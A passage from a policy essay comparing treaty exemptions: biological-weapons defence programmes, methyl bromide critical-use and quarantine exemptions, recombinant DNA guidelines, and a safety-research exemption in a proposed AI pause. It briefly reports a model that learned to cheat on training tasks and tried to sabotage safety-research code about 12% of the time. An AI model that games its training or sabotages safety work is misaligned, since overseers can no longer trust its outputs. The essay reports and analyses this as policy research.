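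Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, exposing far more of it than the treaty did. When American and British experts visited several institutes in 1991, they saw large fermenters and chambers for testing airborne germs, but their hosts insisted that everything was for defence. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, after nearly two decades of deception.

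This was a secret breach, since weapons of this kind were illegal under any reading of Article I. But the defensive exemption made it easier to hide, because the same buildings, staff and equipment could be explained as part of a lawful defensive program. Outsiders who found them still had no proof of a violation.

### The American projects and the failed protocol

On 4 September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed in *The New York Times* that the United States had been running secret biological defence projects. In Project Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency had copies of a Soviet germ bomblet built and tested without live germs, to learn how well the bomblet would spread them. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small germ factory in Nevada to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The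 factory produced a harmless relative of anthrax. Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate an altered anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

Officials said all three projects were defensive, and there is no good evidence otherwise. The bomblets were the hardest to defend legally. Article I's paragraph on weapons does not repeat the words "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and government lawyers had disagreed about whether the tests were lawful. Supporters could argue that a copy built to study a threat was not "designed" for hostile use, but that argument would let a government build almost any weapon by saying it wants to understand it.

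Clear Vision comes close to erosion as defined earlier. The treaty's text stayed the same, but US officials judged work near its limit to be defensive and approved it without asking any other member. The United States also left Clear Vision and Bacchus out of the yearly declarations that members exchange to build trust.

By then the main attempt to add inspections had collapsed. Members had been negotiating a protocol since 1995. An early draft published by the United Nations included a note that its wording did not mean members agreed on its scope or content. The chairman's version of 2001 would have required countries to declare important laboratories, including defensive ones, accept routine visits and allow investigations after an accusation. The United States rejected it on 25 July. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members' conference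 broke up without an agreement.

American officials argued that the 2001 draft protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defence plans and companies' trade secrets. They were partly right about detection, since a laboratory can clean out a fermenter before a visit, but inspectors can also find evidence that is harder to remove. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq discovered that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food for bacteria, in a single year, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Those inspectors had much stronger powers than the protocol would have granted, so the case is better evidence for intrusive inspection than for the protocol.

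The American projects became public about six weeks after the rejection. Some critics suspected that the government had opposed inspections partly to protect these projects. The timing lends some support to this suspicion, but the government also had other objections, and American drug companies had lobbied against intrusive inspections for years.

### Honest danger, false claims and misunderstanding

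Critics of defensive exemptions often treat three problems as one, though each needs a different remedy. The first is that a genuinely defensive project can create the danger it studies. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax were posted to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on vaccines at the US Army's biological defence institute. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the material for the attack came from a genuine defensive programme.

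A foreign inspector would not have prevented this by confirming that the institute worked on vaccines. The useful safeguards are limits on who can handle an agent, secure storage, and a review of whether an experiment is worth its risk. American officials later tried to write such rules for virus experiments.

False claims of defence, like the Soviet Union's, need a different response. Someone has to check whether the equipment and quantities fit the stated purpose, as the International Court of Justice did with the number of whales. A vaccine institute can justify small cultures and test animals but would struggle to justify factories that could fill thousands of bombs.

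Misunderstanding can do harm even if nobody is lying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States had secretly kept its germ weapons after renouncing them in 1969. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991. The belief helped the Soviet programme's managers recruit scientists who thought they were defending their country, though it did not excuse the programme, and the managers had an interest in holding it. The remedy is openness, such as visits, declarations and published results, but a full account of a country's defences also shows an attacker where they are weak.

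### The case for keeping a defensive exemption

Defence against disease has great value even if nobody ever uses a biological weapon, because natural outbreaks would continue under any treaty. Doctors need samples of anthrax and plague to develop tests, vaccines and drugs. Without its exemption for peaceful purposes, the Biological Weapons Convention would have forbidden a good deal of medicine, and probably few countries would have joined. Peaceful nuclear explosions had no comparable benefit, since engineers could use ordinary explosives and drills.

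A ban on defence would also hurt honest countries more than dishonest ones. While the Soviet Union was secretly preparing plague and smallpox weapons, its rivals would have been barred from developing protection against them. Good vaccines and detectors also make an attack less useful, which gives governments less reason to build the weapons. The case for allowing defensive work is strongest for masks, filters and widely used vaccines. It is weaker for making new strains to test whether they defeat a vaccine, because the new strain exists immediately, while the improved vaccine may take years or never arrive.

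Countries could therefore keep the exemption but tighten its limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and requires declarations and inspections. A one-tonne limit would make little sense for bacteria because they multiply so fast. But a biological version could require countries to declare every defensive site, justify large fermenters, and get outside approval before anyone builds a delivery device or makes a germ more dangerous. Under those rules, Clear Vision and Jefferson would have needed approval from outside the agencies that wanted to run them.

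## Exemptions that shrank and restrictions that were lifted on evidence

Exemptions can shrink as well as widen. Japan's research whaling grew for years under permits that its own government issued, but the exemption for "critical uses" of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, fell from 16,050 tonnes in 2005 to zero in 2026. American officials loosened the restrictions on recombinant DNA from 1978, but they did so by rewriting the rules in public after new evidence about the risk.

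### How growers applied for a critical use

Methyl bromide is a gas that growers injected into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. They also used it to fumigate stored crops and mills. Some of the gas escapes and rises to the stratosphere, where its bromine destroys ozone. In 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. No single replacement worked on every crop, so the members allowed exemptions for critical uses.

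The American request for 2005 began in May 2002, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited users to apply and state how much they needed. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph, 2006) recounts that biologists and economists at the agency reviewed each application and combined those they accepted into a single national request. In February 2003, the agency requested about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses.

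*Decision IX/6* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol sets the criteria. A country must determine that losing the pesticide would cause "a significant market disruption" and that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. It must also show that users have done everything feasible to reduce use and emissions, that existing stocks cannot meet the need, and that it has a research programme to find substitutes. A committee of outside specialists reviews every criterion except market disruption, which the country judges for itself.

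The committee belongs to the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). It checks requests against standard assumptions, such as how much gas a grower needs when plastic film covers the soil. It can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or none, or say it cannot assess the request without more information. The member governments then decide by consensus how many tonnes each country may use, and for what. The Montreal Protocol's *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tonnes in an emergency by notifying the treaty's secretariat, but the panel reviews the use afterwards.

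### The dispute over the first American requests

The United States asked to exempt more methyl bromide than all other developed countries combined, and in November 2003 the parties deadlocked. The European Community wanted annual reviews and exemptions that shrank every year. American negotiators wanted exemptions lasting several years and argued that growers lacked affordable alternatives. Developing countries replied that they had meant exemptions to be small, and feared that their farmers would give up the pesticide while competitors in rich countries kept using it. *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Morrissey, 2006) reports that President Bush and some members of Congress considered leaving the treaty.

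The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004) describes a compromise reached at a special meeting in March 2004. Exemptions would last one year. New production and imports could not exceed 30% of a country's 1991 level, and users had to take anything more from stocks. The United States could use 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced or imported. But the treaty had already held developed countries to 30% since 2003, so the American ceiling on new supplies did not fall in the first year of the ban.

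The exemption grew before it shrank. Down To Earth (2004) reported that later in 2004 the parties added more than 2,600 tonnes for the following year. When the expert committee could not verify a country's information, it had given that country the "benefit of the doubt", which partly reversed the burden of proof.

The condition about stocks worked badly in the United States. The EPA would not say how much methyl bromide American companies were holding, and it let other users buy from the same stocks. When it published figures in September 2006, they showed a 2004 inventory of 12,994 tonnes, more than the American exemption for 2005. Companies still produced or imported 7,613 tonnes in 2005. Stocks are private property and not always available where a grower needs them, but it is hard to believe that so little of this inventory was available.

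The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers. In August 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the parties' decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. The other governments could still refuse the United States a tonnage the next year, but nobody could make it meet the conditions on the tonnage it already had.

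### From 16,050 tonnes to none

The amounts below come from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The totals include developing countries from 2015, when their ban began.

| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved | Approved for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
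| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 | 377 |
| 2017 | 341 | 290 | 0 |
| 2022 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 |

Refusals explain only a small part of the decline. The parties approved 86% of the tonnage requested for 2005 and 80% of that for 2011, while requests fell by 84%. Countries may have asked for less because they expected the committee to refuse larger requests, so its influence was probably larger than its cuts. Growers were also changing their methods. The EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names ginger, tobacco, cocoa beans, pistachios and golf courses among the uses that dropped off. Some of the early decline may not reflect new methods, though, because growers could use up old stocks without adopting an alternative.

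Countries phased out their exemptions at very different speeds under the same rules. The European Community, which had asked for 5,754 tonnes for 2005, received its last exemption for 2008, while the United States received its last for 2016. Small uses with no good substitute lasted longest. Although each country had to reapply every year, Australia's approved amount stayed between 28 and 33 tonnes from 2012 to 2022, and Canada's was 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020.

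Canada's last exemption for methyl bromide was for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, where the provincial government had barred the main alternative fumigants to protect groundwater. *Decision XXXVI/8* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and recorded Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026. In June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025), a report by the trade site Farms.com. TEAP (2026) reports that no country requested an exemption in 2026.

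### The quarantine exemption without a cap

The treaty also exempts methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment use. Quarantine treatment, such as fumigating imported logs, stops foreign pests from spreading. Pre-shipment treatment takes place shortly before export to meet official rules on pests in the cargo. Governments leave these amounts out when they calculate how much methyl bromide they have produced and consumed. They don't need approval to do this, and the exemption has no tonnage limit or end date.

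In 2024, 39 countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes this way, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Reported use had dropped by about 20% over a few years, but the exemption never shrank the way the critical-use exemption did, and it now accounts for nearly all the reported use that releases the gas. The amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has barely fallen since 2019.

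Which of the two exemptions applies depends on why someone uses the gas, so countries have room to reclassify a use. The United States is the only country that counts fumigating nursery soil before planting as quarantine. Its nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes under that label in 2009, while the Canadian nursery had to justify a few tonnes to an international committee each year. The American amount appears to have fallen since then, but TEAP has no accurate figures.

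Classification also makes compliance harder to verify. Sri Lanka appeared to have broken its zero limit in 2024, then corrected its report to say that the gas was for quarantine. Argentina reported use above its zero limit for 2025 and had not explained it by late August 2026. Scientists have measured roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year of unexplained emissions from China, possibly as much as all reported quarantine use.

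Some countries have cut their quarantine use of methyl bromide without a treaty limit. New Zealand's use fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, after stricter safety rules made exporters capture the gas, strip bark from logs or use other fumigants. Part of the fumigation only moved abroad, because some logs are now fumigated with methyl bromide on arrival in India. In China, heat treatment replaced nearly all of the roughly 300 tonnes a year that exporters had used on wooden packaging.

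### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

Biologists began to worry about recombinant DNA before the technique was common. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack warned him that the bacteria, which live in the human gut, might escape and spread tumour genes to people. Berg postponed the experiment. By the end of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had shown how to copy foreign genes in bacteria fairly easily, so many laboratories could soon do similar work.

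In July 1974, Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter calling for a pause on two kinds of experiment. They asked researchers not to give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that the bacteria did not naturally carry, and not to put DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The letter asked only for caution in experiments with other animal DNA. Researchers could therefore keep putting DNA into bacteria for much of the work that interested them, which made the pause easier to respect.

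At the Asilomar meeting in February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, agreed to replace the pause with precautions graded by risk and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The biologist Sydney Brenner persuaded many of them to rely partly on weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Such bacteria did not yet exist, so the meeting gave researchers a reason to create them.

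The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory where people worked carefully, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks. Biological containment ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, to EK3. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. Researchers needed P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2, to clone random pieces of primate DNA. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including cloning the genes for botulinum toxin and releasing altered organisms into the environment.

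The guidelines bound only NIH-funded researchers, though other agencies adopted them and companies said they would comply. Some local governments wanted further restrictions. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard University, halted the riskier experiments that the guidelines permitted. It appointed a board of residents who did not work in the field, and they spent months questioning scientists on both sides of the debate. Early in 1977 the board recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

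### The evidence for relaxing the guidelines

The 1976 guidelines assumed the worst about many risks because nobody had measured most of them. One fear was that a harmless bacterium might cause an epidemic after receiving a piece of foreign DNA. In June 1977 specialists in gut bacteria and infectious disease discussed this at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. It had lived in laboratories since 1922 and survived poorly in the human gut. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium needs several traits at once, including the ability to settle in the body, resist its defences and spread to other people, and one inserted gene would not supply them all.

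The same year, molecular biologists discovered that stretches of non-coding DNA interrupt many animal genes. Animal cells cut these stretches out of the RNA copy of a gene before making a protein, but bacteria cannot. Bacteria were therefore much less likely to make a working protein from a random piece of animal DNA than people had assumed. In January 1978, virologists at a meeting in Ascot, England, judged that viral DNA inside K-12 was generally less dangerous than the virus it came from, which laboratories already handled.

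Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested the danger directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12, then fed or injected mice with the living bacteria. The bacteria did not infect the mice. A related test used viruses that infect bacteria to carry two joined copies of the polyoma DNA. These caused some infections, but far less readily than polyoma itself. A nearby resident had sued to stop the work, but a court let it go ahead in 1978. If he had won, the guidelines would have stayed strict partly because nobody could do the experiment that might show they were stricter than necessary.

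The NIH published proposed changes in July 1978, held a public hearing in September and issued new guidelines in December. These exempted about a third of experiments and reduced the containment required for most others. As a condition of the change, Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary in charge of the NIH, enlarged its advisory committee and gave more seats to people from outside the field. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for most work with K-12 to P1 and EK1. In 1982 the committee considered making the guidelines entirely voluntary but rejected the idea.

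### Who objected, and why the change was a revision

Some objectors doubted that tests on one bacterium could settle the question. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, feared that mixing genes across very distant species would create unpredictable dangers. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff stressed that people cannot call back an organism after it escapes. Environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth wanted stricter national legislation. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that the polyoma tests left some routes to harm unexamined, and that the infections in the related test deserved more attention.

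The historian Susan Wright made a more political criticism in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that the public summary of the Falmouth workshop concentrated on epidemics and gave less weight to other risks participants had discussed, such as harm to laboratory workers or the transfer of genes from K-12 to hardier bacteria. Scientists also wanted to prevent legislation and feared falling behind competitors. Genentech, the first well-known company built on the technique, had opened in 1976. These motives don't make the evidence wrong, but they are good reasons to check it closely.

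The change was a revision by the test set out earlier, because the body with authority over the guidelines altered the text, invited objections and gave reasons that others could check. The case is strongest for K-12, which researchers had tested, and weaker for the later extension of lighter rules to other organisms, which relied more on general experience. Martin and Rowe published their results in March 1979, after the first relaxation, so that decision rested more on expert judgement than the usual short account suggests.

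The lack of mishaps since then supports the decision in hindsight, although officials in 1978 could not have known there would be none. The exemptions from the guidelines widened enormously, so the safest conclusion is that a widening exemption can reflect learning as well as evasion.

### Features that went with a shrinking exemption

The critical-use exemption had five features that help explain its decline. The other two sets of rules had some of them at most.

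| Feature | Critical uses of methyl bromide | Quarantine and pre-shipment use | Recombinant DNA guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limit | Tonnes for each country and use | None | Ten litres for some cultures |
| Expiry date | One year | None | None |
| Burden of proof | On the country applying | No application needed | On the researcher, for restricted work |
| Outside reviewer | Expert committee, then all parties | None | NIH committee, with more outsiders from 1978 |
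| Substitutes | Available for most uses, more each year | Good for many pre-shipment uses, fewer for quarantine | Weakened bacteria, from 1976 |

A quantity limit makes growth visible because someone has to request any increase. An expiry date ends the exemption unless someone acts to renew it. When applicants bear the burden of proof, missing information counts against the exemption, provided reviewers don't give them the benefit of the doubt. An outside reviewer matters because an applicant's own government has reasons to be generous, as the EPA was about stocks. Substitutes reduce what applicants lose if they are refused.

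Exemptions seem to shrink most when users have a good substitute and a procedure makes them adopt it. Australia and Canada faced a quantity limit, a yearly expiry date, the burden of proof and an outside committee, yet their small exemptions hardly changed for years while growers had no suitable alternative. Exporters already have several pre-shipment treatments that TEAP considers at least as effective as methyl bromide, but they still use the gas where no rule stops them. This evidence is only suggestive, because importing countries sometimes require methyl bromide by name, so an exporter may have no choice.

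The critical-use exemption had all four procedural features from the start and the quarantine exemption had none, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. We cannot tell, for example, whether a yearly expiry date would have worked without the tonnage limit, or whether either would have worked without the committee. The recombinant DNA case does not help much, because the NIH was deciding how dangerous the work was, whereas everyone already agreed that methyl bromide harmed the ozone layer.

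Methyl bromide was also unusually easy to count. Only five countries still produced it for quarantine use in 2024, and governments could control most of the supply at factories and ports. A recombinant DNA experiment needed a few flasks and some enzymes, so a yearly quota on such experiments would have been much harder to enforce.

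## Exempting safety research from an AI pause

Most people who want to pause or slow frontier AI also want safety research to continue. Safety research makes AI models better understood, more reliable or less dangerous, while capabilities research lets them do more, or do the same with less compute. A rule that allows safety research but forbids capabilities research is a purpose exemption, like the one for scientific whaling. It is harder to apply than the whaling exemption because a single experiment can be both kinds of research, and a developer who calls it safety research may be sincere.

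### The case for an exemption

The argument rests on four premises:

- A pause is valuable mainly because researchers can use the time to make AI safer.
- Much of their work needs capable models and a lot of compute.
- A pause without an exemption would stop that work or leave it short of compute.
- The exempted work would not restore much of the progress that the pause prevents.

Supporters rarely spell out the last premise, and most of the disagreement is about it.

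The premise about time is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their proposed worldwide halt only when several conditions are met. One of the conditions is that alignment researchers, who try to give AI the goals its developers intend, have a years-long record of solving problems. A halt that stopped alignment research could never meet that condition. But Scher and colleagues also want time to deal with unemployment and concentrated power, so a pause without any safety research would still have some benefit.

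In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If a race at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would, so the whole gain comes from the extra safety research. The model assumes that safety research reduces the danger. In the model, a company loses little by committing compute before it knows how well the research will work, "unless safety work also advances capability", an exception that matters for exempting safety research from a pause.

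Some safety research needs capable models because it studies how they misbehave. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks in the company's real training environments. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. They could not have observed this in a model too weak to discover the cheats. Monitoring also takes compute, since a company may need to run one model to check the behavior of its others.

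Researchers also want to use models to do research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* is a forecast that its author built in about a week and considers very uncertain. It predicts that automation will speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, because capabilities research gives clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. It therefore recommends that companies give safety researchers privileged access to models, which a pause with a safety exemption would do by law. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the first models able to do general research may not be able to solve alignment, and by the time a model could, it might be too dangerous to use.

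None of this settles how much safety research needs models newer than those that exist when a pause begins. If researchers could work on those models for years without running out of important questions, the exemption could be small.

### How safety research has improved capabilities

Training from human feedback began largely as safety research. Engineers often cannot write a scoring rule that captures what they want from a model, and a model trained on a crude rule may find ways to raise its score without doing the task. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, tried using human judgments instead. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A second neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the score for reinforcement learning. With about 900 comparisons, which took less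 than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI trained the model on both. In 2022, the company reported that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out that November and set off a race among companies to build rivals.

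The method mostly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining, so it arguably made models more useful without making them more capable. Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that companies would soon have made their models useful by other means and that withholding the method would have hidden how far AI had come. He may be right about both. But an official who had to classify the project in 2021 as safety or capabilities research could have justified either label, and the choice would have had large commercial consequences.

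The two aims are now part of the same stage of training. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. For example, stopping a model from cheating on programming tasks makes it more honest and also a better programmer, since customers have no use for a program that passes its tests by a trick.

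Some safety research overlaps less with capabilities research. A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons restricts what a product does, and a test for dangerous abilities doesn't have to change the model. Studies of how a network works internally are harder to classify, because an explanation of why a model fails can also suggest how to build a better one.

The developer usually decides what to call a project, and it knows far more about the project than any regulator. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic's own staff made this first count, though the company plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would help. Once compute labeled as safety research is exempt, staff at any company have reason to prefer that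 label. If a project has two aims, they can record the more convenient one without lying.

### Restricting research by its effects

Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to train models outside monitored data centres, and more efficient AI chips. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, is allowed as long as it does not advance general abilities. The article applies regardless of a researcher's motives and has no exemption for safety research, but a safety project that does not advance general abilities would not need one.

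An international body called the Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted research as either prohibited or controlled. Members would not be allowed to conduct, fund, teach or publish prohibited research, but they could continue controlled research if they monitored it and opened it to the division for review. The division could move the boundary when conditions changed, or when a researcher or company asked. This could permit a valuable safety method, but also a long series of doubtful projects. Moving the boundary without new evidence about the risk would erode the restrictions rather than revise them.

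The planned length of the halt explains much of this strictness. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. Suppose a safety exemption allowed enough progress to cut it by a factor of only 1.2 a year. After 20 years, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 38 (1.2²⁰), and developers could train dangerous models with a small fraction of the compute that inspectors were watching for. The same rate of progress would hardly matter in a one-year slowdown.

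In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) classify AI companies' activities for use in limits on compute. They want a definition of capabilities work under which cutting that work would slow AI substantially, even if companies reframed their projects to fall outside the definition. They also want reasonable experts to agree on how it applies. The simplest definition that meets these aims, they note, would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They exclude some activities because companies could then use the remaining compute to improve safety, and because letting outsiders use the models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

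In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt capabilities work by mistake. If their exclusion for "narrow safety activities" proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping it.

Overcounting capabilities work makes the limit harder to evade but hurts safety research. Suppose a company may use 20% of its compute for capabilities work, and an auditor places a doubtful safety project in that category. The project must then compete for chips with the training of the next product, and will probably lose. Projects that improve how models behave are most at risk because they overlap most with capabilities research. Overcounting is still sensible if outsiders or a separate fund can pay for the best of these projects. Otherwise, a strict definition could push companies towards safety research that is easy to classify, whether or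 not it is important.

### Dividing a company's compute

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose using a classification of this kind to account for a company's compute. The company would record every job on its chips, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and use AI and its own staff to sort the jobs into categories. It would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside audit. Then it would move compute away from capabilities research. The paper illustrates the effect with two invented sample disclosures.

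| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

By one estimate, a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) by about a year.

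A safety exemption could go wrong in the category of other research and development. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen say that capabilities compute includes anything with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. That would cover training from human feedback. But their category for other research allows work with "minimal" benefits to capabilities, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard. A company could therefore classify many projects that improve capabilities somewhat as other research.

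Suppose half of the 11% labelled as other research actually improves capabilities. The true share of capabilities research is then 19 + 5.5 = 24.5%, about 29% above the declared 19%. The company would still have cut its capabilities research by more than 60%, so an error of this size would weaken the scheme but not defeat it.

The damage depends on how large the exempt share is relative to the restricted one. If a company declares a share *c* of its compute for capabilities and *s* for safety, and a fraction *f* of the safety compute also improves capabilities, the true capabilities share is *c* + *fs*. In its August proposal, AI Futures Project considered a much tighter limit, with 5% for capabilities and 25% for safety. The group assumed the safety compute would help capabilities as much as another 5%, so *f* was one fifth and the true share was 10%, double the declared one. If *f* were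 one half, the true share would be 17.5%, 3.5 times the declared one. A generous safety allowance therefore needs the most careful labelling when the limit on capabilities is tight.

Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were mislabelled, the sample would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mislabelled project. But readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that capabilities work can end up in the wrong category "without explicit deception".

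Chip-hours are also an imperfect measure of progress. Training on human feedback changed the AI industry, but when OpenAI applied it to its largest version of GPT-3, it took less than 2% of the compute that had gone into pretraining. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is usually reasonable, because companies use a lot of compute testing ideas that fail before they find one that works.

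### Waiting periods for new models

The waiting period that Amodei proposed implicitly exempts safety research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, which would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" until the wait was over. This restriction does not cover safety research. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer than the initial 60 to 90 days.

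On the third day of the wait, engineers might ask the new model why their training tasks reward cheating, then fix the faults it finds. The next model might then be more honest and also better at programming. The engineers would have followed the rule if "to enhance" refers to their purpose, but they might have broken it if the phrase refers to the effect. Under the first reading, the company's own account of its motives would decide most cases, much as Japan's did before the whaling judgment. An agency would also have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. Otherwise, a company could improve its models in many small steps without ever triggering the wait.

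Lifland used AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what the wait would achieve. The figures are medians from wide ranges.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

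Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model, however small, an assumption he calls generous. He assumed that the company would keep up the shorter wait until AI reaches these levels. These delays are smaller than a simple sum of the waits, such as Häggström's 84 days, would suggest. This is probably because researchers keep working with the previous model during each wait, so they lose only the extra help that the new one would have given.

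Even so, a 14-day delay is longer than some measures that sound tougher would achieve. Lifland estimates that delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He considers the 60- to 90-day wait a good first step, but he wants a longer one and would prefer companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. The delays would be even shorter if companies labeled much of their capabilities work as safety research and continued it during each wait.

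### A safety project under the whaling court's test

The whaling court asked whether a programme's stated aims could explain its methods and its scale. A regulator could apply the same test to AI research. Suppose a company under a limit on capabilities research wants an exemption to stop its newest model from cheating on programming tasks. It plans to compare three training methods, and because results vary from run to run, it needs five runs of each. That makes 15 runs in all, but the company asks for 60.

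| Court's factor | What the regulator finds | Does it support the exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the restricted method | The newest model cheats in ways that small models do not, but nobody tried last year's model | Partly |
| Scale | 60 runs would take 4% of the company's compute | Only if the aims require it |
| Choice of sample size | The comparison explains 15 runs, and the other 45 try out different mixes of programming tasks | For 15 runs only |
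| Plan against practice | A trial of six runs used two each for the three methods, as planned | Yes |
| Time frame | Six months, with a review after three | Yes |
| Results | The company has published its findings from the trial, including a method that failed | Yes |
| Cooperation | Two university groups helped to design the tests for cheating | Yes |

The project is real safety research by people who share their results. But its aim does not explain the need for 45 of the runs, and a company would also test mixes of programming tasks to find the best training data for its next product. The regulator could approve 15 runs, ask for a trial on last year's model first, and count the rest as capabilities research, without having to determine the company's hidden motives.

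This approach catches padded safety projects but does little about overlap. The 15 justified runs might still produce a model that is much better at programming. OpenAI's work on human feedback would probably have passed too, since it used modest compute, had a clear aim and led to published results. The quality of the science made no difference to the value of a whale's meat, but in AI, successful safety research can itself be the commercial gain.

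A regulator would therefore have to ask what happens to the trained models and the method afterwards. It could require the company to delete the 15 models after measuring them, which would keep the knowledge but remove the immediate product. It could also make the company publish the method, so that rivals gain as much as the company does. Neither condition would stop the method from improving later models. If that improvement looked large enough, the regulator would have to weigh it against the gain in safety, which the court never had to do in the case of Japan's whaling.

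### Four ways to design the rule

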